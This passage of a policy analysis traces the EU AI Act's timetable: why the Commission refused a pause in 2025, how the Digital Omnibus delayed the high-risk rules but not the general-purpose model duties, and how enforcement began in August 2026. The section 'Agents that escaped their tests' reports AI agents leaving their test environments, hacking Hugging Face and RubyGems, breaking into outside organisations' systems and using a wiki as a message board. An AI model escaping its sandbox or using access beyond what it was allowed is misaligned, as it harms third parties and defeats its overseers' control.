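Extra time is more useful where the guidance cannot be finished quickly. The Commission warned in its Omnibus proposal that the lack of standards for high-risk systems could significantly increase compliance costs. A company that has to guess what a standard will require may pay for the same work twice. Martens agreed that postponing the high-risk rules would buy time to write the standards. But he also expected a delay to prolong uncertainty for investors, because the Commission had promised more guidelines, which he thought would take years and might be out of date by the time they appeared.

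There is some evidence that talk of a delay was itself disruptive. On 6 August, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that the possible delay had left companies in "regulatory limbo" over the high-risk rules and given opponents of the Act an opening to lobby for changes. Virkkunen had already noticed in June that companies were less willing to engage. Neither account measures how many companies stopped preparing or how much they saved by doing so.

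The Omnibus then took about eight months to become law, less than the year or more that Martens had predicted, but it still entered into force only six days before the first main group of high-risk rules would have applied. Companies that had counted on a postponement were proved right, while those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than necessary. Caroli and Uuk had warned of this penalty for early movers in July 2025. The outcome also gives companies a reason to doubt the new dates. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament's internal market committee, lists legal certainty among the main controversies over the Commission's proposals.

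For general-purpose models, the year without fines is a rough test of what companies do with extra time. In the first week of enforcement, researchers found training summaries that they could not find in January 2026, which suggests that the prospect of fines did more to get the work done than more time would have. The two-year pause would have postponed the fines too.

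## Why did the Commission refuse a pause in July 2025?

The Commission answered the companies' letter of 3 July within a day. At its midday briefing on 4 July, a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would decide whether to pause the Act's deadlines. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. He said that Parliament and the Council had adopted the dates as legal deadlines, that the Commission's job was to enforce the law, and that there was "very little we can do about it" (European Commission, transcript of *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025).

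As an enforcer, the Commission can't suspend a law by announcement. But it also proposes changes to EU laws, and it had already proposed postponing two others that year. The high-risk date had the same legal status as the general-purpose date, yet the EU later moved only the high-risk date. Something besides the law must explain the difference, and in July 2025 part of it was timing.

### What Regnier left open

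Regnier mentioned the simplification package planned for later that year but did not say whether it would change the Act's dates. Another spokesperson told Euractiv that "all options remain open for consideration at this stage", as IAPP reported. The headline of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* similarly described the Commission as refusing a "generalised" grace period "at this stage".

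The high-risk rules were the main open question. Virkkunen had promised a decision on them by late August, and it would depend partly on whether the technical standards were finished, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A reporter at the briefing said Virkkunen had also promised the standards for August and wanted companies to have a year to comply once they were final. The reporter added that nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026. If that was right, giving companies a year would have moved the high-risk date to the summer of 2027.

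Regnier did not defend the August forecast. "The standards will be ready when they will be ready," he said, pointing out that the Commission does not write them. Asked again whether a decision would come in August, he referred back to Virkkunen's remarks. He had ruled out a pause while Virkkunen, his commissioner, was still considering one for the high-risk rules.

That decision then slipped. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board*, suggested it might come on 18 September, when the board of member states' representatives that advises on the Act was due to meet. On 23 September, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay, even as the Commission considered proposing one in November or December. According to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans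 at LIBE meeting*, a Commission official appearing before Parliament's civil liberties committee would not rule out a partial pause, saying only that the Commission wanted "to make sure that the rules work in practice". On 19 November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

### How the EU moves a date

An application date is part of the text of a law, so the EU needs another law to change it. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes the usual route, which for a change of date works like this:

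1. The Commission adopts a proposal and sends it to Parliament, the Council and the national parliaments. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to make one and has to explain a refusal.
2. National parliaments normally have eight weeks to examine it. The EU can waive this period in urgent cases.
3. Parliament and the Council each examine the text, and both must approve the same version. The first reading has no time limit, and amendments usually mean negotiations between the two.
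4. The presidents of both institutions sign the law, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. It can enter into force the next day.

The eight weeks alone come to 56 days, so a pause before 2 August would have needed the waiver. It would also have needed Parliament's urgent procedure. Under Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2024), the Commission, the Council, a committee or a political group can request it "as a result of unforeseen developments". Members vote on the request at the start of the next sitting after its announcement, provided they have the proposal in the official languages. They can then, exceptionally, vote on the law without a committee report.

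### The sustainability precedent

The EU had used this fast route in spring 2025 to postpone its rules on corporate sustainability, the example Poland cited in June. The Commission split its changes into two proposals. One changed only the dates, while the other changed what companies had to report and took the slower route. The first became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), which gave many companies two more years before they had to report. Its stated aim was to spare them "unnecessary and avoidable costs" while the EU simplified the rules. The EU had therefore recently accepted almost the same argument that the AI companies made in July.

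The Commission made the proposal on 26 February. On 20 March, EU leaders asked for it to be adopted by June, according to RegFollower, and the Council endorsed the text unchanged on 26 March. Parliament agreed on 1 April to use the urgent procedure, by 427 votes to 221, according to the European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence*. Members approved the delay on 3 April by 531 to 69, the European Parliament announced. The Council formally approved the text on 14 April, and it was published on 16 April, 49 days after the proposal.

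The companies published their AI Act letter 30 days before the 2 August deadline. Even if the Commission had proposed a pause that day, a law following the sustainability timetable would have been published 19 days after the deadline. To publish it by 1 August at that pace, the Commission would have had to propose it by 13 June.

Parliament's calendar was tighter still. Its last session before the summer recess ran from 7 to 10 July, according to Agence Europe's *Motion of censure, trade negotiations, climate and budget on agenda*. The sustainability delay had taken 36 days from the Commission's proposal to Parliament's final vote. At that pace, the Commission would have had to propose a pause by 4 June for Parliament to vote on it before the recess. That was two days after Poland put the idea in writing and two days before ministers discussed it.

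Mark Foster, an adviser at the consultancy Kreab, wrote on 19 June in *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back* (2025) that a delay was unlikely because the suggestion had come "much too close to the application date". He saw some merit in the idea but thought the EU should have decided by early 2025.

### Faster and slower examples

Two other postponements help show how much of the refusal the calendar can explain.

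| What the EU postponed | Proposal | Parliament's vote | Publication | Days from proposal to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules, 2020 | 3 April | 17 April | 24 April | 21 |
| Sustainability rules, 2025 | 26 February | 3 April | 16 April | 49 |
| Battery supply-chain duties, 2025 | 21 May | 10 July | 30 July | 70 |

The postponement of the medical device law shows that 30 days could be enough to pass a delay. The Commission proposed it on 3 April 2020 (Simmons & Simmons, *The EU Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) has been postponed*, 2020), and it was in force three weeks later (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2020/561*, 2020). But this was during the first wave of COVID-19, when the EU feared shortages of medical equipment, and Parliament approved the postponement by 693 votes to 1 (European Parliament, *Parliament decides to postpone new requirements for medical devices*).

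The AI Act had no comparable emergency or consensus. The companies' letter came out on a Thursday, and Parliament's last session began the following Monday. The Commission would have had to draft, adopt and translate a proposal over a weekend, then persuade members that a code already two months late was an unforeseen development. Ferguson and Dunderberg (2025), in *European Parliament plenary session July 2025*, also expected a motion of censure against the Commission to dominate the session. A third of the members voting had opposed the urgent procedure for the sustainability delay, even though EU leaders had collectively requested it.

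The battery law is the more uncomfortable comparison for the Commission. Battery makers were due to start checking their supply chains for social and environmental risks on 18 August 2025, about two weeks after the general-purpose duties began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1561* (2025) delayed that date by two years, partly because governments were taking longer than expected to designate the independent bodies that would verify compliance, and partly because schemes meant to help companies comply still needed work. Parliament approved the delay on 10 July, the day the code of practice came out. The vote was 542 to 97, according to the European Parliament's *Amending Regulation as regards obligations of economic operators concerning battery due diligence*.

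The battery makers therefore got much what the AI companies had requested, a two-year delay because the means of compliance were late. But the Commission had proposed that delay on 21 May, 43 days before the AI companies' letter, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2025/0129/COD*. It could have proposed postponing the general-purpose duties then too, since the code had missed its own deadline on 2 May. By July it was too late to do so, but the deadlines for those duties had been just as legally binding in May.

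### A late law was still possible

By July the EU could hardly have stopped the duties from starting on 2 August, but lack of time doesn't explain why the Commission proposed no pause at all. It could have proposed a law to suspend the duties from the autumn. They would have applied for a few months first, but without fines, so the wait would have done companies little harm. The sustainability delay was similar, because the EU postponed some companies' reports on the 2025 financial year when several months of that year had already passed.

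A suspension in the autumn would have been awkward, since companies that had complied on time would then have seen the rules lapse. Parliament might also have wanted a delay shorter than two years. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, told an IAPP event that a delay was "acceptable" but that a long one could deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work".

The Commission therefore chose not to propose a law, and it never fully explained why. The most likely reason is that it had little to lose by waiting. The code was days from publication and would address the companies' most concrete complaint about the general-purpose duties. The high-risk rules were still thirteen months away, so the Commission had time to see whether the standards would arrive and to put any delay into the autumn package. Regnier did not give this reason. He spoke of taking the concerns of industry and member states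 seriously, and did not mention the groups that had defended the dates.

### Could the Commission have delayed without a law?

The Commission could have kept the deadlines without enforcing them. For general-purpose models, the Act's year without fines already had most of that effect. Less than three weeks after Regnier ruled out a grace period, the Commission also promised leniency to companies that signed the code, which gave them one in practice. Regnier's statement was still accurate about the law, because the duties remained binding.

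The same approach would not have worked for the high-risk rules, because national authorities enforce most of them and the Commission cannot promise leniency on their behalf. Companies that wanted a dependable delay to those rules needed an amendment to the Act.

The other possibility, which the AI Board was discussing in early July, was to postpone the code until the end of 2025. News reports differed on what this meant. Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025) reported that the code itself might not come until then. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) reported that the Commission would present the code within days and expected companies to sign in August, but that the code would probably take effect only at the end of the year.

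A reporter at the 4 July briefing asked Regnier what "implementation" meant for a voluntary code. Regnier confirmed that the code would come out in the coming days, and said the date from which signatories committed to following it "can be discussed". Reuters had the better account, and the Commission was not planning to withhold the text.

If the code had started later, a company releasing a new model that autumn would still have had to obey the Act, but could not have relied on the code to show that it did. This would have left companies worse off than having the code on time, unless the AI Office also agreed to be lenient with them until the code took effect. The AI Office could offer that leniency without delaying the code.

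The Commission endorsed the code on 1 August without setting a later starting date. It was lenient towards signatories until 2 August 2026, seven months beyond the date under discussion in July, and offered to work closely with them so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delays.

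## Why did the Digital Omnibus delay the high-risk rules and leave the general-purpose dates alone?

After the general-purpose duties began in August 2025, supporters of a pause focused on the high-risk rules. On 19 November, the Commission proposed postponing those rules, and Parliament and the Council approved new dates the following June. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

### A narrower demand

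In July the companies had cited Mario Draghi's diagnosis of Europe's weak competitiveness. In a speech in Brussels on 16 September, he called for a pause only to the Act's next stage, the high-risk rules, until the EU better understood their drawbacks. He accepted that the Act's first rules had taken effect without major trouble and that the code of practice had helped clarify developers' responsibilities.

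On the same day, the Commission opened its call for evidence on simplifying digital law. It reported receiving 513 responses by 14 October, after 718 to three related consultations that spring. It summarised the feedback as broad support for simpler and more coherent rules, with some disagreement over individual measures. These numbers are a poor measure of support for a pause, because the consultations also covered data and cybersecurity law.

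Denmark, which held the Council presidency, pressed for the delay more openly. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued that companies could not comply with the high-risk rules without standards and guidelines. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she told Agence Europe on 10 October. The Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported pausing parts of the Act. At a September round table held by the digital-rights group CDT Europe, some governments asked to suspend the high-risk duties but wanted any pause to be "limited and targeted".

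Olsen's argument doesn't work for general-purpose models, because their providers had a code, guidelines and a template from July. Governments that based their case on missing standards therefore had little reason to ask to pause those providers' duties too.

Like the rights groups that wrote in September, CDT Europe warned that the prospect of a pause was leading governments to put off appointing their enforcement authorities. By November the Commission was citing the missing authorities as one of its reasons for a delay.

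### The proposal of 19 November

The Commission gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Companies had no harmonised standards to follow, and many governments had not yet designated their national authorities or the bodies that check certain products before sale. The Commission expected these gaps to raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

It did not simply propose a later date. Its first design tied the start of the rules to the guidance that companies were waiting for:

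1. The Commission would decide when enough support was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or its own guidelines.
2. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, listed in Annex III of the Act, would start six months after that decision. The rules for AI in regulated products, covered by Annex I, would start after twelve months.
3. Without a decision, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

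If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the guidance was ready, a company selling hiring software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and a maker of medical devices from March 2028.

This approach combined Poland's idea of conditional dates with a fixed limit, which an open-ended pause lacked. But it left companies unsure when the rules would start, and the German AI Association (2026), which otherwise welcomed the proposal, objected that they could not plan around it. A company might have prepared for December 2027 and then learned that it had only six months. The Commission could also have used its own guidelines as grounds to start the rules before the standards existed.

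The association also cited projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a sign of how heavy the burden was, but that forecast covered the whole package of digital reforms, not just the AI Act.

The proposal also contained many changes unrelated to dates. It would have relieved companies of their duty to ensure that staff understood AI, extended small companies' privileges to somewhat larger ones, and ended the registration of some systems. The Commission put these changes and the new dates in the same proposal, whereas in the sustainability case it had proposed the new dates separately. The rights groups had correctly predicted in July that changing the dates would lead to other changes.

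### Why the proposal left models alone

The Commission did not explain at length why it left the general-purpose duties out of the delay. It described them as "already applicable" and listed the code of practice, guidelines and templates among the measures that had made the Act clearer.

The reasons for postponing the high-risk rules hardly applied to providers of general-purpose models, which had a code of practice to follow and answered to the Commission rather than to national authorities. Pausing the general-purpose rules would also have suspended duties already in force, whereas the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

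Even CCIA Europe, which had asked in June to postpone the general-purpose duties, now had other complaints. It called the compute threshold for systemic risk "outdated" and regretted that the proposal did not raise it, according to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. It also objected to the Act's attempt to apply EU copyright rules to what companies do outside the EU. Leaving the threshold unchanged mattered less than CCIA Europe suggested, because the Commission can change it without a new law.

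In the final Omnibus, Parliament and the Council made one change to the rules on codes of practice. They removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to adopt the code even if companies refused to sign. Parliament and the Council reasoned that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment. The change limits the legal weight a code can have, but does not affect providers' obligations under the Act or their deadlines.

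### Was it deregulation?

Consumer and rights groups objected as soon as the proposal came out. Agustín Reyna, the head of the consumer federation BEUC, called it "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

Reyna's criticism covered a wider package that also changed data protection law. The criticism is hard to sustain against the high-risk delay alone, because that delay helps any company that sells AI for hiring or lending, including European ones. Norwood's example is more relevant, because credit scoring is a high-risk use. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply to a bank's model, but the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight will start 16 months later than planned.

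That February, BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued in more detail that the delay weakened consumer protection and undermined the work of businesses that had already prepared. It also objected that the Commission was changing much more than it had promised, without an impact assessment. The *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission*, from the German trade union federation DGB, supported simplification in principle but doubted that these proposals would achieve it or remove existing legal uncertainty.

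Safety-oriented groups had less reason to oppose the proposal because their arguments had mostly concerned general-purpose models, and the Commission had left model providers' duties and deadlines in place.

The Commission answered the charge of deregulation by saying that its amendments were "technical in nature" and did not lower the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. It argued that they did not affect which systems the Act regulated or "the substantive requirements" for those systems.

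This is mostly true of the high-risk requirements, which companies will eventually have to meet. But the proposal would also have ended the duty to register for providers that decide their own system is not high-risk even though it is used in a listed area. BEUC considered that duty the only public check on such decisions. Ending it would have been a substantive change, even if it saved companies some paperwork.

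The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules apply. These systems must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. For example, a hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the original dates, but under the new dates it may never have to comply if its design stays the same.

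Parliament and the Council also clarified that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Liberties had warned in October 2025 that companies would use a delay to put systems on the market without the required oversight, and this exemption gives them a reason to do so. It will matter less for software that changes often, because a significant redesign ends the exemption.

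The Commission's defence of its procedure was weaker. It had said an impact assessment would have no meaningful policy options to compare, but Parliament and the Council soon chose a different way of setting the dates.

### Parliament and the Council choose fixed dates

According to Visser's *AI Omnibus*, most of Parliament's shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow a law for their political groups, favoured pausing the deadlines. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, seeking fixed deadlines for the high-risk rules and a ban on AI systems that generate sexual content without the consent of the people shown (Fergurson and Sochacka, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

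The member states also preferred fixed deadlines. In effect, the two institutions kept the latest dates in the Commission's proposal and dropped the possibility of an earlier start. In April the software industry association BSA welcomed their agreement on fixed deadlines.

Fixed dates let companies plan. They also remove one reason for industry to work slowly on the standards, because a missing standard no longer postpones the rules. But the rules may now start before the standards are ready. In the final law's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not create duties, Parliament and the Council wrote that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time". If it doesn't, companies could again face a deadline without them, as they did in 2025.

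The harder dispute was about AI in regulated products. Annex I divides product laws into two lists. Makers of products covered by the first list, such as medical devices and toys, have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. For products covered by the second, such as aircraft, the EU writes corresponding requirements into their own laws. BSA supported an amendment from Parliament that would have moved the whole first list into the second. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but disagreements over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq.

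Early on 7 May, Parliament and the Cypriot presidency of the Council reached a deal that moved only machinery to the second list. For the other products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify where existing safety laws give equivalent protection, so companies do not have to meet the same requirement twice.

The deal also softened several of the proposals that BEUC had opposed:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
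|---|---|---|
| Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Staff understanding of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sensitive personal data used to detect bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
| Privileges for somewhat larger companies | Extended | Extended |
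| AI that generates intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) credits Parliament with introducing the ban, which followed a scandal over images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The ban strengthened the Act, whereas rights groups had expected that reopening it would only weaken it. However, the same law also contained the delay they had opposed.

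### The request to include general-purpose models

During the negotiations, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an anonymous paper in the German parliament's lobby register, also called for reviving the broader pause. It compares Parliament's wording with the Council presidency's, which suggests that it dates from the spring of 2026.

The paper asked the EU to pause the whole framework, explicitly including the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties, and to set a single starting date no earlier than August 2028. It argued that the delay would give the EU time for a "competitiveness-driven review" and companies time to prepare.

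The request went further than the companies' letter of July 2025, in which they had asked for a two-year delay before the model duties began. By the spring of 2026 those duties had been in force for more than six months. To grant the request, the EU would have had to suspend them until at least three years after they began and delay the first possible fines by two years.

The paper also promised legal certainty. Suspending duties that companies already had to meet would have made future dates harder to trust, although a single date would have been simple. A full review could also have changed the rules again, so companies might not have known what to prepare for.

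The final law contains no explanation for leaving the general-purpose dates unchanged. The most likely explanation is that Parliament and the Council both wanted to delay the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were missing, and neither problem justified suspending the duties on models. Time was also short, because if a new dispute had held up the law beyond 2 August, the high-risk rules would have started on their original date, the outcome industry most wanted to avoid.

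The paper also called for regulators to consider how their enforcement affects competitiveness and innovation. Parliament had proposed a paragraph to this effect, but the final law does not contain it. The paper further called for the ban on sexual images to exempt providers with effective safeguards. The final ban largely exempts them, unless they intend their system to produce such material.

### The vote and the final dates

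Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which compiles Parliament's official roll calls.

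Most of the support came from the centre-right, the Socialists, the liberals and the Greens. Three groups to the right of the centre-right cast 135 of the abstentions, and the Left cast 31 of the votes against. French members were unusually reluctant, and 57 of the 73 who voted abstained. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, saw growing political divisions despite the comfortable majority.

The Greens voted 35 to 2 in favour, with nine abstentions, although rights groups had opposed any delay. By June, rejecting the law would have meant losing the new ban and letting the high-risk rules begin within weeks without the standards. Members may therefore have voted for the final text without supporting the Commission's original idea.

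The Council approved the law on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and health ministers, according to the Council's record. The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July. The law took 247 days from proposal to publication, about five times as long as the sustainability delay.

| What applies | Original date | Proposal of November 2025 | Final date |
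|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
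| High-risk rules for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for products. The companies' letter had asked for two years.

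### The four-month delay for marking AI content

One postponement does affect companies such as OpenAI and Google, but as providers of AI systems. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. It covers general-purpose AI systems, which are products such as chatbots that people can use for many tasks.

A company that released a chatbot in May 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, but if it released a new chatbot in September, it had to mark the output from the start. In both cases, the company's duties for the underlying model, such as documentation and the training summary, kept their separate deadlines.

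Industry had wanted a longer delay. In a letter of 5 May, ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, supported the Council's position that the rules should be delayed until February 2027, arguing that smaller companies needed time to develop reliable watermarks. The German internet industry association eco asked for a "technologically realistic" approach to marking text. Parliament and the Council settled on a four-month delay so that providers could adapt without disrupting the market.

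The Act's other transparency duties kept their date of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). From that day, companies had to tell people when they were talking to an AI system and had to label deepfakes. Liberties had opposed postponing the deepfake labels.

### More power for the AI Office

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more authority over AI systems. The Commission already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models. Now the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines, which the EU designates under the Digital Services Act.

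The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that Google built on Gemini, for example, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool that an unrelated start-up built on Gemini. National authorities also remain responsible for some systems that companies build on their own models, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts, and for some systems provided by financial institutions.

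For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, copy records and order a company to correct a breach. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make legally binding. The Office can also impose fines, and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders. National Law Review compares these powers to those of European competition regulators.

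A national authority that suspects one of these companies of a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it won't. This partly addresses BEUC's concern. It had welcomed stronger central enforcement but did not want it to weaken national authorities, often the first place consumers turn.

BEUC also worried about staffing. It thought the AI Office already lacked the resources for its existing work and warned that "one bottleneck should not replace another". In its original proposal, the European Commission had estimated that the new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could transfer from other work. The final law requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not specify how many staff, and it leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process.

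## What has the unchanged timetable led to since August 2026?

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the companies behind general-purpose AI models. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. It had also pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins to other organisations' systems by AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. It had not announced any fine or any finding that a company had broken the rules.

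### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers build on one another, and a case would normally move through them in this order:

1. The AI Office talks to the company informally. These "compliance dialogues" have been its main tool since 2025, and it intends to use formal powers where they prove insufficient, according to a Commission FAQ summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).
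2. The Commission requests documents or information. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
3. The Commission evaluates the model, itself or through independent experts. It can do so to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.
4. The Commission asks for measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a company to meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
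5. The Commission imposes a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act uses the word "requesting" for measures, but a company that refuses them risks a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the other grounds as breaking the Act's rules, denying access to a model, and failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly. In each case the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can therefore fine a company for a misleading answer even if its model meets every requirement.

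The Commission does not always have to follow this order. It can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 does not set that condition for a restriction or recall. A case can also end early if a company offers, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission makes that promise binding.

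The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months.

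The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. A fine takes longer, because the company must first receive the preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total.

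### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in the week of 24 August, as Virkkunen said in an interview on 26 August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler dates the information requests to Monday 24 August. They went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman cited in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the date 1 September, which is when the Commission discussed the requests publicly, not when it sent them.

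More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, Euractiv reported, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen asked these developers how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

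On copyright, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions. Outsiders could already see the first breach, as the AI Accountability Lab had found 20 summaries missing in early August.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not find them that simple. The questions showed that the AI Office expected companies to have used the year without fines to work out whether their models carried systemic risk, write the documentation, and either sign the code of practice or find another way to comply. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request gets a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

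Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the August letters, which went mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the AI Office. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. On 11 September, the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

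### Agents that escaped their tests

The requests followed several incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Six days later researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages.

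Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when the Commission had received it. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Regnier said, adding that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

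On 11 September Regnier told the providers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen thought it was new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents, but considered a recall unlikely.

In October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says Euronews reported that the office had sent the two companies requests about the July incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the requests closely matches the safety questions of August, so they may not have been a new round of requests.

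In its November questions, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It might not, because it regulates models on the EU market, and the Hugging Face attack came out of a company's internal tests and hit an American platform. But the Commission interprets the duty to manage systemic risks as also applying before release, and the wiki was in Austria. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a fine, the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide whether that interpretation is right.

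The incidents also show that the duties achieved little on their own. The duties had been binding for nine months when OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems and for almost a year when Hugging Face was hacked. Earlier enforcement might have led the companies to isolate their tests better, but nothing published so far shows that it would have.

### Who can report a breach?

The AI Office opened three reporting channels around the start of enforcement, and they cover different complaints. PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising technology, compared their rules:

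| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches of the model provider's duties | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches concerning models, or systems the AI Office supervises | Yes |

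The public complaint tool excludes breaches of the duties for general-purpose AI models. An author who thinks Google's training summary leaves out too much cannot use the tool to complain, but a start-up that builds on Gemini can use the complaint channel for downstream providers.

However, the start-up has to give its name, and Google could see the complaint when defending itself. A small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. Employees run less risk of exposure, because the whistleblower tool lets them answer follow-up questions anonymously. They are also more likely than customers to know about a rushed safety test.

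The Commission is writing further procedural rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. It published a draft on 12 October, accepted comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The equivalent rules for models have been final since July.

### What would a two-year pause have changed?

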